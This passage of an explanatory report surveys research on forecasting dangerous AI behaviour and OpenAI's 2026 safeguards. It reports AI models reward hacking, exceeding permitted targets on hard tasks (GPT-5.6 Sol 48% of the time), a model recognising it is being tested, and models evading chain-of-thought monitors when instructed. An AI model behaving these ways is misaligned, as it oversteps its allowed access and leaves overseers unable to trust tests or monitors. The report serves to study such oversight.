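- Biderman and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which training passages a large model would memorise, using smaller models and partly trained checkpoints. They preferred false alarms to misses, because a false alarm only discards a cheap trial run while a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage. An alarm during a frontier run has a different balance of costs, since a false one interrupts the expensive run itself.
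- Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast rare harmful answers. A test with 1,000 questions may produce none, even if a million questions from users would. They found that the highest probabilities of a harmful answer grow predictably with the number of questions, so a small sample can indicate the risk at up to a thousand times its size.
- Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted reward hacking during training on human feedback. Their model used signs such as how far the system had drifted from its starting behaviour and how varied its outputs were. It gave a higher score to a case that led to reward hacking than to one that did not 82% of the time.

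Developers could combine these methods with internal measures. Researchers could fine-tune a small model until it has a dangerous ability, then study the circuit responsible before any large model acquires the ability by itself. They would then have to check whether ordinary training builds the same circuit, because fine-tuning might produce the behaviour differently.

### What developers do now

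OpenAI's accounts of its 2026 models describe safeguards that rely mainly on behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI found these failures during limited internal use and paused access. It then built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

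After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI built a test for a later model, GPT-6 Astra. The test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But the news site Transformer reports that Astra can recognise when it is being tested, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its own tests less useful. Astra may therefore have stayed within its permissions partly because it recognised the test.

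OpenAI also monitors chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. These reveal more than the answer does, but they are text that the model produces, not measurements of its weights or hidden states. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card, the model's safety document, that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors, mostly when testers had instructed them to, and that this makes auditing methods beyond the chain of thought important. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the ability to monitor chains of thought has "no good substitute now".

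It is unclear whether any developer uses internal measures to guide a large training run. According to Barez and colleagues, this would require the developer to decide in advance on an acceptable range for a measure and a response to any breach, then track the measure across checkpoints. After a breach, the developer would change the training and check that the problem had gone and did not return. Researchers have demonstrated some of these steps separately, but as of November 2026 no published system had carried out the whole process at scale.

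Developers sometimes pause training for safety reasons. The blog thezvi reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning runs until it had better safeguards. The author's best guess is that the company was responding to misbehaviour that had become too obvious to ignore.
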